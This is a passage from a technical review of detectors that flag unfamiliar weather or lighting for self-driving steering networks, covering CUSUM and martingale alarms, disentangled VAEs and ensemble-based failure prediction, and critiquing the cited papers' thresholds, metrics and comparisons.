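| SVDD, window of 5 images | 2 false alarms, 15.1 images | 1 false alarm, 20.9 images |
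| SVDD, window of 10 images | 1 false alarm, 14.4 images | 0 false alarms, 17.8 images |
| SVDD, window of 20 images | 1 false alarm, 12.0 images | 0 false alarms, 13.3 images |

At all of these settings, the detectors raised an alarm in all 92 episodes with unfamiliar rain, with delays between 0.6 and just over 1 second. Much of the delay must be due to the gradual increase in rain, since the VAE detector with ten reconstructions could respond in five images if the p-values dropped at once to their lowest level. SVDD was usually faster than the VAE and did best with the longest window, perhaps because moderately low p-values add up over a longer window. For example, twenty p-values of 0.1 give an ln M of 8, compared with 3.6 for ten.

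The episodes are too short for the false-alarm counts to show that false alarms are rare. The 108 episodes last about seven seconds each, which is less than 13 minutes of driving in total. A detector that raised no false alarms in that time could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true rate of up to one every four minutes. The counts also cover only these 108 familiar episodes, so it is unclear how Cai and Koutsoukos treated alarms raised in the other 92 before the rain passed the limit.

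Another reason for caution is that Cai and Koutsoukos probably chose the thresholds, δ and τ, on the same episodes they used to evaluate them, which tends to make results look too good. They searched for values that kept the average delay below 25 images, and in their 2022 paper they also limited false alarms. They report both quantities for the 200 test episodes and don't describe a separate set of episodes for the search.

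Small changes in the thresholds caused errors. With an SVDD window of ten images, a τ of 12 produced a false alarm, 14 produced no errors, and 15 led to one missed episode in 92. Similarly, the VAE detector with 20 reconstructions raised two false alarms at a δ of 16 and a τ of 250, made no errors at 18 and 240, and missed one episode at 19 and 235. Thresholds that happen to avoid both kinds of error on one set of episodes will probably make a few mistakes on the next. A fairer test would set the thresholds on half of the episodes and report the results on the other half.

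Cai and Koutsoukos point out that engineers can also choose the thresholds from familiar data alone. This would avoid tuning the detector to one kind of rain, which matters if it also has to detect fog or glare.

### Unlike the training data, or unlike the last few seconds

A p-value shows how an image compares with the calibration set, regardless of the images before it. To find change points, Ramakrishna and colleagues also test whether the current image differs from the ones just before it.

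The two questions can have different answers, as the following table shows for a network trained on brightness from 0 to 50 per cent.

| Brightness during the drive | Unlike the training data? | Unlike the last few seconds? |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 25 | No | No |
| Jumps from 10 to 40 | No | Yes, at the jump |
| Rises from 40 to 60 over two minutes | Yes, after one minute | No |
| Is 60 from the start | Yes | No |
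| Jumps from 25 to 60 | Yes, after the jump | Yes, at the jump |

A detector that compares images with the calibration set should not raise an alarm when brightness jumps from 10 to 40, because both levels are familiar. Suppose the jump raises the average score from 0.3 to 0.6, while scores in the calibration set range from 0.1 to 0.7. A typical p-value might then fall from 0.6 to 0.2, which is too high for the martingale to grow much. But a detector that subtracts the average score of the previous 20 images from that of the latest 20 would get a difference of 0.3 and could raise an alarm.

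The slow rise has the opposite effect. At 13 images a second, two neighbouring windows of 20 images are about 1.5 seconds apart, so brightness increases by only a quarter of a percentage point between them. That difference would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between images, even if the light had become much brighter than anything in the training data.

Ramakrishna and colleagues tested a change detector on three 50-second simulated scenes. They averaged the scores of the last 20 images and fed the average into a CUSUM test with a δ of 0.75 and a τ of 1.2. In one scene nothing changed, and the detector raised no alarm. In another, brightness jumped to a high level and stayed there. In the third, brightness was high only between 9.5 and 29.5 seconds, and they report that the detector identified both changes. The delay was 11 images, or a little under a second.

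However, their CUSUM test compares the moving average with a fixed number, 0.75, rather than comparing the latest images with the ones before them. It would never raise an alarm in the example above, in which the average score jumps from 0.3 to 0.6. If the score were 0.9 from the start, S would grow by 0.15 per image and the alarm would sound after nine images, although nothing had changed.

The test scenes can't reveal this weakness, because brightness jumped to a level outside the training range. The first images after the jump differed from both the training data and the images before them, so either kind of detector should have responded. A jump between two familiar brightness levels, or a slow drift out of the training range, would show which difference a detector responds to.

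It is also unclear how useful a change alarm would be for a steering network. DAVE-2 computes each command from a single image, without using earlier ones, so a jump between two familiar light levels shouldn't cause an error by itself. The jump could still matter while the camera adjusts its exposure. But cars in a city often pass under bridges and through the shadows of buildings, so a detector that reported every sudden change in light would raise alarms constantly there.

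### Guarantees for correlated data

Statisticians have long studied how to detect a change quickly without frequent false alarms. They measure false alarms by the average time until one occurs when nothing has changed. For a car, this is more useful than the percentage of images that cause false alarms, because engineers can set a requirement such as no more than one false alarm in 100 hours. A common measure of delay is the average delay for the worst combination of when the change starts and what happened before it.

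CUSUM offers the best possible trade-off between detection delay and false alarms when the data are independent and their distributions before and after the change are known. The delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. If each unfamiliar image adds one unit of evidence on average, allowing one false alarm an hour gives a delay of about ln 72,000, or 11 images. Allowing one every 100 hours gives a delay of about 16 images. Video frames that largely repeat one another each add less evidence, so the delay is longer for the same false-alarm rate.

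Recent work extends such results to data points that depend on one another. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, monitor a network that predicts the paths of other vehicles. They found that its errors alternate between a low and a high level even in familiar traffic. On a highway, each level tends to last for several steps. They model this with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state switches at random between two modes, each with its own range of errors. The probability of a switch at each step was between 0.15 and 0.32 in their highway data and about 0.9 in dense, unstructured city traffic.

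Their detector divides the errors into blocks of 50 and forms pairs of consecutive errors, (eₜ₋₁, eₜ). Unlike single errors, the pairs show how often the errors switch between low and high. For each block, the detector measures the distance between the distribution of these pairs and their distribution in familiar data. It subtracts an allowance from this distance, adds the result to a CUSUM total, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold b. A run of high errors no longer counts as strange by itself if familiar data contain such runs.

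The guarantee on false alarms is:

average time to a false alarm ≥ m × e^(q × b)

Here m is the block length and q is a constant that depends on the data and the allowance. A second formula gives an upper limit on the worst-case delay that increases linearly with b. If q were 1, raising b from 5 to 10 would raise the guaranteed time between false alarms from about 7,400 steps to 1.1 million, while the limit on the delay would at most double.

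This solves the problem that independence causes for the martingale, but it assumes that the errors follow the hidden Markov model and that the change moves their distribution further than the allowance. Guo and Su set the allowance to the average distance they measured on familiar blocks. This seems too low, because the total then has no downward drift when nothing is wrong, so the time between false alarms doesn't grow exponentially.

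In tests on three sets of recorded traffic, the detector's delay was 15 to 35 per cent shorter than that of other sequential methods with a similar false-alarm rate. When Guo and Su compared scores without the stopping rule, a threshold that caught 95 per cent of unfamiliar cases also flagged 24 to 39 per cent of familiar ones. They created the unfamiliar cases by shifting recorded vehicle paths by about half a metre, partly to represent the effects of hazards such as snow on the road. None of the tests used camera images of bad weather.

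A steering network couldn't use the method in the same form, because the correct steering command never becomes known and so the network's errors can't be measured on the road. A path predictor's errors can be, since the other vehicles' true positions become known moments later. Engineers could use image scores instead of errors, because these scores also stay high for several frames when the car passes a traffic sign. They would then have to check on many hours of familiar driving whether two modes are enough to describe signs, bridges, shadows and everything else that temporarily raises the score.

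## Can a detector tell whether rain or brightness caused the alarm?

An alarm from any of the detectors described so far means that recent images look unusual, but it doesn't identify what is unusual about them, and the right response can depend on that. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder*, give the example of a driving network trained only in dry cities. On a rural road, they would return control to the driver if nobody had properly analysed the hazards there. In rain, switching to a more cautious driving network may be safer than suddenly handing control to an inattentive driver. If the rural road caused the alarm but the system identified the cause as rain, the car would keep driving itself on a road nobody had approved it for.

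Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest that when heavy rain spoils the camera images, the car could switch to a controller that uses radar or lidar (a laser scanner). In their experiments, however, CARLA's autopilot, which gets its information directly from the simulator, took over the steering after every alarm, whatever its cause. The experiments therefore can't show whether knowing the cause makes the car safer.

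### One classifier for each condition

The obvious approach is to train a separate detector for each feature. Ramakrishna and colleagues did this for comparison, training one deep SVDD network on scenes with varying rain and another on scenes with varying brightness. They combined the two so that an alarm from either network raised the overall alarm. They also built a second pair from VAEs that use reconstruction error.

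Both pairs gave the wrong cause on a new road where rain and brightness were familiar. A network trained on rainy scenes measures how far an image is from those scenes, whatever the reason for the difference. Unfamiliar buildings therefore set off both the "rain" and "brightness" networks.

The brightness networks detected almost nothing in the scene with heavy rain, which is also hard to explain. The supposed reason is that they hadn't been trained on varying rain. But the brightness scenes contained rain at only 0 or 5 per cent, so rain at 60 per cent should have been even less familiar to these networks than to the rain networks.

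Separate networks also need more memory. One reconstruction VAE used 3.6 GB and a pair used 7.2 GB, while Ramakrishna and colleagues' single network used about 2.7 GB, including the checks for rain and brightness. For a dataset with 38 labels, they project 136.8 GB for separate VAEs and 10.96 GB for their method. The figure for separate VAEs is 3.6 GB multiplied by 38, but much of that memory is probably used by software that all the networks could share. The trained VAE of Rahiminasab and colleagues needs 12.3 MB for its weights and parameters, so 38 networks of that size would take less than half a gigabyte.

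### Finding a latent variable for each feature

Ramakrishna and colleagues train a single β-VAE and look for one latent variable that responds to rain and another that responds to brightness. A β-VAE minimizes:

loss = reconstruction error + β × divergence of the latent variables from the standard normal distribution

With β at 1, this is an ordinary VAE. A higher β increases the penalty for storing information about the image. Suppose that encoding a detail lowers the reconstruction error by 2 and raises the divergence by 1.5. Keeping the detail lowers the total loss when β is 1 but raises it when β is 1.4, because the weighted divergence then rises by 2.1. The larger penalty is meant to make the network store independent features in separate latent variables, a property called disentanglement. If β is too high, the network discards these features too.

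They start by grouping the training scenes according to the feature that varies most. One group has precipitation at 5, 40 and 50 per cent, and the other has brightness at 9, 25 and 40 per cent. They use these groups to choose β and the number of latent variables, n, with a measure called the mutual information gap. For each feature, the gap is:

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H

I₁ is the most information that any single latent variable carries about the feature, and I₂ is the second most. H is the feature's entropy, the information needed to specify its value. Three equally common rain levels have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the best variable carries 1.2 bits about the rain level and the second best carries 0.4, the gap is (1.2 − 0.4) / 1.58, or about 0.5. A gap of 1 means that one variable identifies the level perfectly and no other carries any information about it. The final measure is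 the average gap over rain and brightness.

Each combination of β and n requires training a new network. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore used Bayesian optimization, which estimates from earlier trials how the gap depends on β and n, then tries the combination with the highest expected improvement. This search took 14 hours and selected a β of 1.4 and an n of 30. A search through 360 combinations took more than a week to reach the same answer. Neither search tried fewer than 30 latent variables, so a smaller n might have worked better.

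The final step is to choose which latent variables to monitor. For each scene, the method calculates the average change in each variable's divergence from one image to the next. It then calculates the variance of this average across the scenes in each group, and keeps the four variables with the highest variance for each group.

| Latent variable | Variance across the rain scenes | Variance across the brightness scenes |
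|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| L25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| L0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| L20 | Not in the top four | 0.07 |
| L29 | 0.02 | Not in the top four |

Ramakrishna and colleagues use all five variables together as the general detector. L2 ranks highest for rain and L25 for brightness, so they use these two to identify the cause.

The ranking can miss the variable it is meant to find. Suppose that rain is constant within each scene, as the scene descriptions suggest, and that a variable's divergence is always 0.5 in light rain and always 3 in heavy rain. The variable would distinguish light from heavy rain perfectly, but its divergence wouldn't change between images of the same scene, so its variance would be zero. The method ranks variables higher if their divergence fluctuates more in some scenes than in others. This may work for rain, because the streaks move from image to image, but it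 seems less suitable for a constant level of brightness. Ramakrishna and colleagues acknowledge that their method is difficult to apply to recordings in which features don't change gradually.

### Results on the five scenes

Both feature variables responded correctly in the plots for all five test scenes. When rain jumped to 60 per cent, the general detector and L2 raised alarms and L25 did not. When brightness jumped, the general detector and L25 raised alarms, while L2 reacted slightly but stayed below its threshold. All three raised alarms when rain and brightness rose together. On the new road, only the general detector raised an alarm, which implied that something other than rain or brightness had changed. None of the three raised an alarm in the nominal scene.

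The separation depends partly on the alarm settings, which are stricter for L2 and L25 than for the general detector. Under the stricter settings, evidence accumulates only when p-values are typically below about 0.04, so L2 can react noticeably to brightness without raising an alarm. Ramakrishna and colleagues chose the settings after several trial runs and don't describe a separate set of scenes for choosing them, so they may not separate the two features as well in other scenes.

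They also compared networks chosen in different ways. They calculated F1 on the nominal scene, the scene with both shifts, and the new road. Minimum sensitivity is the lower of the detector's recall values in two scenes, one where only rain left the training range and one where only brightness did.

| How β and n were chosen | β | Latent variables used | F1 (%) | Minimum sensitivity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
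| Largest gap, Bayesian optimization | 1.4 | 5 of 30 | 96.98 | 96 |
| Largest gap, random search | 1.5 | 5 of 40 | 80.75 | 35 |
| Training objective, Bayesian optimization | 1.0 | 5 of 30 | 95.83 | 63 |
| Training objective, Bayesian optimization | 1.0 | All 30 | 85.89 | 73 |
| Training objective, random search | 1.2 | 5 of 30 | 94.9 | 71 |
| Training objective, random search | 1.2 | All 30 | 89.73 | 53 |

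The network with a β of 1.4 and five selected variables did much better than the one that used all 30 variables without grouped scenes, which reached an F1 of 85.89 per cent and a minimum sensitivity of 73 per cent. But these networks differ in both β and the number of variables. The ordinary VAE, with a β of 1, reached an F1 of 95.83 per cent with five selected variables, so most of the improvement in F1 came from the selection. The higher β may explain the better minimum sensitivity, but the network may also have done well by chance, because the table has only one result for each design.

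The 96 per cent may not be recall. Each of the two scenes has 234 OOD images, so a detector with 96 per cent recall would miss about nine of them, but this detector's average delay was 12.6 images. Either the delay was shorter in these two scenes, or the figure is the share of alarms that were correct, which is what the paper's swapped formula for recall calculates.

F1 and minimum sensitivity measure whether the general detector raises an alarm, not whether L2 and L25 identify the right cause. The only figure for identifying the cause comes from the new-road scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a "precision" of 46 per cent for their system in recognizing that neither rain nor brightness was responsible, compared with about 1 per cent for the pairs of separate networks. This would mean that the system was right on 46 per cent of the relevant images if they used their swapped formula for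 precision, or that 46 per cent of its positive answers were correct if they used the usual one. Neither reading fits well with the plot for this scene, in which L2 and L25 never reached their thresholds.

The comparison with 1 per cent also favours their system. The pairs of networks could not indicate that something other than rain or brightness had changed, so they had little chance of succeeding on the new road. Two feature variables that never reacted to anything would have been right throughout the new-road scene. A fairer test would vary rain, brightness and road independently over many drives, and count how often the system reported each cause when it was present and when it was absent.

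Ramakrishna and colleagues also tried their method on a few real street images, but with traffic and pedestrians instead of weather. In a scene of 70 images that mostly lacked pedestrians, the variable for pedestrians raised an alarm on all but the first nine. They contradict themselves about the traffic in this scene, first saying that it was within the training range for most images and later that there was almost none. If there was almost none, the traffic variable should have raised an alarm too. It did not, so the result is hard to judge.

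### Did the network separate rain from brightness?

By the paper's own measure, the network hardly separated rain from brightness. The largest mutual information gap was 0.0018 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a feature with an entropy of 1.58 bits, this means that the most informative variable carried on average only about 0.003 bits more information about the feature than the runner-up. Either several variables carried nearly the same information, or none carried much. The calculation may also have missed a real separation, in which case it was a poor way to choose the network.

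Even a high gap wouldn't guarantee that the system can identify the cause. The gap measures whether the information about a feature is concentrated in one variable, but the same variable can hold the information about both features. If L25 encoded rain and brightness perfectly and the other variables encoded neither, the gap would be 1, but either rain or brightness could have caused an alarm from L25.

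The selected variables overlap. L2 varied almost as much across the brightness scenes (0.07) as across the rain scenes (0.09). The scenes may explain part of this, since brightness also differed a little between the rain scenes, as did rain between the brightness scenes. Ramakrishna and colleagues recommend attributing an alarm to both features if one variable is sensitive to both, but they treated L2 as a variable for rain alone.

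Their account of which variables are informative is also the wrong way round. They describe the informative ones as lying close to the standard normal distribution and the others as lying farther away. But if the encoder returns the standard normal for every image, the value drawn from it is pure noise and contains nothing about the image. For each latent variable:

information about the image ≤ average divergence from the standard normal

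A variable needs 1.58 bits of information to distinguish three equally common rain levels perfectly. That is 1.10 in the natural-logarithm units of the divergence formula, so the variable's average divergence must be at least 1.10. A variable with an average divergence of only 0.02 would be almost useless for identifying rain. *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks*, a shorter work-in-progress paper by Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, describes the relation correctly. The mistake may not have affected the choice of L2 and L25, because the ranking uses changes in divergence, not how close a variable is to the standard normal.

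The shorter paper also uses a β of 1.4 and 30 latent variables, but its rain variable is L30 and its brightness variable is L3. The numbering has no fixed meaning, so engineers have to identify the variables again whenever they retrain the network. The gap in that paper was even smaller, at 0.000072.

### Why training on images alone doesn't guarantee separation

A VAE trained only on images has no reason to prefer one variable for rain and another for brightness over two mixtures of them. Suppose that r measures rain and b measures brightness, and that both are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The following two variables are then also independent and standard normal:

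u = (r + b) / √2

v = (r − b) / √2

A decoder can recover rain r and brightness b from u and v, so it can produce the same images from either pair. But if r rises from 0 to 2 while b stays at 0, both u and v rise to 1.41. A detector that used u to measure rain and v to measure brightness would report a change in both, although only the rain had changed.

Rahiminasab and colleagues cite a general proof that unsupervised training can't guarantee disentanglement without an inductive bias in the data or the network. Real VAEs have inductive biases because their design and training make some ways of storing information easier than others. But nothing ensures that these biases lead a VAE to separate the features an engineer cares about.

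Ramakrishna and colleagues use the scene labels to choose a network and its variables, but not to train the network's weights. They can therefore pick the learned variable that best matches rain, but can't make the network learn a better one. The training scenes also make rain and brightness harder to separate. Heavy rain never coincided with high brightness in those scenes, so one variable running from dim and wet to bright and dry could describe much of the variation.

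Sometimes the cause is an unfamiliar combination of features, such as levels of rain and brightness that are each familiar on their own. A system that checks one variable for rain and another for brightness may miss this combination.

### Training with partial labels

Before training their VAE, which has 30 latent variables, Rahiminasab and colleagues assigned variable 3 to rain and variable 6 to the city. They sorted 3,000 CARLA training images into four groups, one for each combination of low or moderate rain and one of two cities. This is weak supervision, because the network learns from the groups and doesn't need an exact rain value for each image.

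The training loss includes two kinds of penalty alongside the usual VAE terms. When two images come from the same city but have different rain levels, an adaptation penalty applies if variable 3 has similar distributions for both, and an isolation penalty applies if any of the other 29 variables differ. The same penalties apply to variable 6 when the city differs and the rain level is the same. The mixtures u and v would therefore score worse than r and b, because a change in rain alone would alter both u and v.

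The detector also now finds two clusters of familiar values for each variable and flags an image that is unlikely to belong to either. This replaces its earlier comparison of each image with the standard normal distribution. If it flags an image on variable 3 but not on variable 6, the system attributes the change to rain.

The AUROC was 0.98 for rain and 0.89 for the city. The rain test was fairly easy because it used four intensity levels with gaps between them. Dry weather counted as out-of-distribution, since the training images contained only low and moderate rain.

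The mix of images in the rain test is a more serious problem. The test used 1,296 images from the four training groups and 1,296 from eight other groups, and Rahiminasab and colleagues state that familiar and unfamiliar images were equally common. But 324 of the images from the other groups show familiar rain in an unfamiliar city, so the numbers are equal only if these images counted as OOD for rain. If they did, the rain variable could score higher by reacting to the city, which the isolation penalty should prevent.

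Rahiminasab and colleagues report that their network did better than three earlier methods, including one by Ramakrishna and colleagues. On the new images, the values selected with Ramakrishna's method were a β of 3.13 and 152 latent variables. The comparison lists separate selected variables for rain and city for the other two methods, but only one, number 125, for Ramakrishna's. If Ramakrishna's method used number 125 for both features, it couldn't have told them apart.

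The experiment didn't include brightness. Das, Yuhas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Latent Space for Meteorological Out-of-Distribution Detection via Weak Supervision*, cover rain, darkness and lightness. They too choose a latent variable for a feature in advance and train it so that its value rises with the feature's intensity. One added loss term trains the network to classify the intensity correctly, and another controls where each intensity lies along the variable. Labels for a quarter of the training data were enough.

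An ordered variable could show both how heavy the rain is and whether it is unfamiliar. If light, moderate and heavy rain have values of about −2, 0 and 2, a value of 1 suggests rain between moderate and heavy. Rain heavier than any in the training images should have a value above 2, but training can't guarantee this.

Das and colleagues tested their method on images from CARLA and Duckietown, a platform with small robot cars, and generated the rain in two ways. In CARLA, they report F1 and precision scores at least 15 higher than existing methods', presumably in percentage points. This is a large improvement in detection, but F1 and precision for one feature don't measure whether the rain variable stays unchanged when only the brightness changes.

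### Estimating or naming the weather directly

Another option is to estimate the weather from the image and compare the estimate with the range in the steering network's training data. Halin, Piérard and colleagues (2024), in *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization*, trained networks on up to 500,000 CARLA images to estimate a joint probability distribution over six settings: cloudiness, fog, precipitation, puddles, wind and the height of the sun. If the steering network's training range for precipitation ended at 50, engineers could calculate the probability that the current value is higher.

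One image may fit several kinds of weather, and a distribution over weather settings can represent this ambiguity. In one example, two CARLA images look almost identical although their weather settings are very different. A third image, rendered with the average of the two sets of settings, looks unlike either. A network trained to give a single best estimate could therefore return weather that doesn't match the image. The ambiguity also prevents any detector from reliably identifying the cause of an alarm from such an image alone, however well it separates its latent variables.

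To check the predictions, they drew weather settings from the predicted distribution for an image and rendered the scene again with each set. Most of the new images looked very similar to the original, so much of the uncertainty was justified. But all nine of their models were overconfident. For example, regions that a model gave a 68 per cent chance of containing the true weather contained it less than 68 per cent of the time. If the car chooses its fallback based on the cause, this overconfidence could make it commit to the wrong one when it should allow for several explanations.

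Combining images could help, depending on the method. Halin and colleagues average the distributions from many images to describe the range of weather in a collection. If a car drives through steady rain and every image leaves the same uncertainty, the average is as uncertain as a single image. To narrow down one constant cause, the system would have to look for weather that fits all the images, while accounting for how much neighbouring video frames repeat one another.

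The approach also requires training images from the whole range of conditions, including those unfamiliar to the steering network. An engineer who has such images in a simulator could train the steering network on them, which might remove the need for the alarm.

Vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together, may need few or no examples. Sural, Naren and Rajkumar use such models in *ContextVLM* to recognize driving conditions, and they want cars to handle challenges that include heavy rain, snow and low light. A named condition is easier to act on than a high value of L25. But the system still has to compare a label such as "heavy rain" with a record of the steering network's training conditions. The label is also too coarse to distinguish precipitation of 50 from 60 in CARLA, the difference that Ramakrishna and colleagues wanted to detect.

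For rain and brightness, simpler measurements may be enough. Many cars already have a rain sensor on the windshield, and software can calculate an image's average brightness. If engineers recorded both during training, the car could compare current values with the recorded range and use a general detector for everything else. Neither Ramakrishna and colleagues nor Rahiminasab and colleagues compare their latent variables with these measurements. A rain sensor would not detect spray on the camera lens or reflections on a wet road after the rain has stopped, so a latent variable might work better in those cases.

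## Can a monitor predict unsafe steering, not just unfamiliar images?

A rain sensor or a latent variable for rain describes the conditions around the car, but not how well the network steers in them. An image can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the steering can be safe or unsafe, which gives four combinations:

| | Safe steering | Unsafe steering |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | Drizzle in daylight on an ordinary road | Low-sun glare in a bend, which the recordings include but which hides the lane markings |
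| Unfamiliar image | Rain slightly heavier than any in the recordings, with the lane edges still visible | A cloudburst in which the network follows reflections on the wet road |

An OOD detector should raise an alarm on every unfamiliar image, while a monitor that predicts failures should raise one whenever the steering is about to become unsafe, even when the image is familiar. The two would raise nearly the same alarms if unfamiliar images usually led to unsafe steering and familiar ones rarely did.

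An experiment by Cai and Koutsoukos shows that unfamiliar images don't always lead to a crash. They applied their detection method to a steering network that comes with the CARLA simulator and painted two black lines on the road at a right-hand turn to draw the car off its path. They varied the position and angle of the lines over 105 drives. The method raised an alarm in all 105, but the car crashed in only 69. All the alarms were correct as warnings of unfamiliar images, but 36 of them, about a third, were unnecessary as warnings of a crash.

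The perfect detection rate is weak evidence because every drive had painted lines, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have achieved the same result. The detector was also trained on only 506 images of undisturbed driving at noon, while the steering network was trained on 14 hours of human driving, so the detector could flag scenes well represented in the network's training data.

Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a detector could tell the harmless lines from the dangerous ones using only the images. Whether a line is dangerous also depends on the steering network, since one network may ignore lines that another follows. Several monitors therefore use the steering network itself.

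### Disagreement between networks

A deep ensemble is a group of networks that engineers train on the same images from different random starting weights. Training pushes the networks towards the same command on familiar images and leaves them free to differ on unfamiliar ones. For M networks with commands fₘ(x) and an average command f̄(x), the disagreement on image x is:

variance = (1/M) × Σ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))²

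The following invented example has five networks.

| Image | Correct command | Commands of the five networks | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle bend, familiar weather | 2° | 1.8°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.1°, 2.2° | 2° | 0.02 |
| Gentle bend, heavy rain | 2° | −1°, −1°, 2°, 4°, 6° | 2° | 7.6 |
| Sharper bend, glare | 5° | −0.2°, −0.1°, 0°, 0.1°, 0.2° | 0° | 0.02 |

Heavy rain raises the variance of the five networks' commands from 0.02 to 7.6, although a car that followed the average command would still steer correctly. In the glare, all five networks steer almost straight ahead and miss the correct command by about 5 degrees, yet the variance is as low as in familiar weather. This could easily happen in practice because the networks share the same training images and therefore the same gaps. If glare makes a bend look like a straight road, they may all make the same mistake. Engineers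 can make an ensemble more varied by using different designs or different samples of the training data, but this cannot recover a lane marking that the camera did not record.

Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network. Dropout means switching off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally disable it after training. If they leave it on, each run on the same image gives a slightly different steering command, and the monitor computes the variance over many runs. This avoids training several networks, but the repeated runs take time and all use the same underlying weights.

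A network can also predict its own variance. It then has two outputs, a command μ and a spread σ, and training minimizes:

loss = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln σ²

Suppose the network is typically wrong by 2 degrees on blurred images of bends. The loss is 2.0 if the predicted spread σ is 1 degree, 1.2 if it is 2 degrees, and 1.5 if it is 4 degrees, so training favors a σ that matches the actual error. This works for uncertainty that appears in the training data, such as places where human drivers steer differently. But σ is also an output of the network, and training doesn't constrain it on unfamiliar images any more than it constrains the steering command.

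A monitor can also use the steering network's attention maps, or saliency maps. ThirdEye, a monitor from 2022, computes a map for every camera image and turns it into a score. Its most successful version appears to score the change from one map to the next. That score would rise if the network's attention jumped from the lane edge to a reflection, but it could stay low if the network steadily followed the reflection.

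*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trains a second network to predict the steering error of NVIDIA's PilotNet. The second network made better predictions from attention maps than from camera images. The paper defines an error of more than 5 degrees at the steering wheel as unsafe. That is about a third of a degree at the front wheels of a typical car, and at 15 metres per second a constant error of this size would take the car out of its lane in about two seconds. Predicting the steering error is the most direct approach, but the second network can learn only from images with a known correct command. In fog unlike anything in either network's training data, its predictions may be as wrong as PilotNet's steering.

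Disagreement between networks can also help a car choose where to drive. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020), several networks rate each possible path, and the car picks the path with the best average rating or the best worst-case rating. Suppose three networks rate path A at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and path B at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Path A has the higher average, but path B has the better worst-case rating because one network rates A at only 0.1. The researchers trained all the driving systems in one CARLA town and tested them on unusual turns, busy streets, hills and roundabouts, with ten randomized trials per route. These shifts change the road and the traffic, so the tests don't show whether disagreement would help in unfamiliar rain or light.

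### SelfOracle: counting cars that leave the road

To test whether a monitor predicts failures, researchers must first define failure. A steering command has no clear boundary between right and wrong, and the best command for a new scene is usually unknown. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) therefore count a failure when the car leaves the road or hits something, instead of judging individual commands.

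SelfOracle averages an autoencoder's reconstruction error over recent images. It fits a probability curve to the errors on familiar images and sets the alarm threshold so that a chosen share of them, such as 5 per cent, should exceed it. Tests in the Udacity driving simulator used three steering networks, including DAVE-2, on three tracks. Each network drove every track in sunshine, in a day-and-night cycle, in rain, in snow, in fog, and in each of these three kinds of weather combined with the day-and-night cycle, making 72 drives of two laps each at up to 30 miles an hour. The intensity of the weather and light rose and fell over a 60-second cycle.

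They then divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. A prediction counted as correct if SelfOracle raised an alarm in a window that ended more than four seconds before a failure. The table gives the results for the version with a VAE.

| | Lower alarm threshold | Higher alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted | 405 of 526 (77%) | 294 of 526 (56%) |
| False-alarm rate in changed weather or light | 11.9% | 5.2% |
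| False-alarm rate in familiar conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of alarms followed by a failure | 28% | 32% |

The paper's introduction reports a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in familiar conditions alongside the 77 per cent figure, but the rate in the results is 4.6 per cent at the threshold used for that figure. With three-second windows, that is about one false alarm a minute. The higher threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes, but SelfOracle then misses 44 per cent of the failures.

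Reconstruction error helped predict failures. A failure followed 5.7 per cent of all windows in changed conditions, and about five times that share of the windows that triggered an alarm. However, heavier weather both raises reconstruction error and causes more failures, so a simple measure of how hard it was raining might have predicted them equally well.

This also affects the claim that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead. Its performance hardly declined as the warning time increased, but Stocco and colleagues caution that this may be partly because conditions on the tracks worsen gradually. An alarm six seconds before a crash may simply have been a response to weather that was already bad.

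The results for the individual networks show the limits of a monitor that uses only images. Chauffeur, which uses the previous 100 images as well as the current one, had 121 windows that preceded a failure, and DAVE-2 had 196. SelfOracle predicted a similar share of the failures for both, but raised 392 false alarms for Chauffeur and 304 for DAVE-2. Only 20 per cent of its alarms for Chauffeur preceded a failure, compared with 33 per cent for DAVE-2. Chauffeur drove safely through more of the bad weather, but the images were just as unfamiliar, so more of the alarms were unnecessary.

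Another version of SelfOracle shows that a monitor can have a good AUROC and still miss most failures. It predicted each image from the preceding ones and reached an AUROC of 0.915, almost the same as the VAE's 0.924. At the threshold meant to allow 5 per cent false alarms, it raised no false alarms in familiar conditions but predicted only 10 per cent of the failures. Its score separated dangerous windows from harmless ones fairly well, but the fitted curve set the threshold far too high.

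### Do ensembles predict failures better?

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout with SelfOracle and ThirdEye. The comparison uses three sets of recordings of DAVE-2 networks in the Udacity simulator, with 265 failures in total. The first set has extreme weather and darkness, and the second has milder rain, fog and snow. In the third, deliberately faulty networks drive in sunshine. An OOD detector would be expected to miss the failures in this third set, because the conditions are familiar even though the steering is unsafe.

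The table shows the percentage of failures predicted, followed by precision. The figures are averages over warning times of one, two and three seconds.

| Monitor | Extreme weather and light | Milder weather | Faulty networks in sunshine | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100 / 42 | 89 / 91 | 92 / 100 | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 91 | 93 / 98 | 17.7 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 96 / 22 | 83 / 26 | 95 / 63 | 13.6 ms |
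| SelfOracle | 95 / 72 | 84 / 44 | 57 / 65 | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 94 / 19 | 75 / 12 | 95 / 43 | About 105 times as long as the ensembles |

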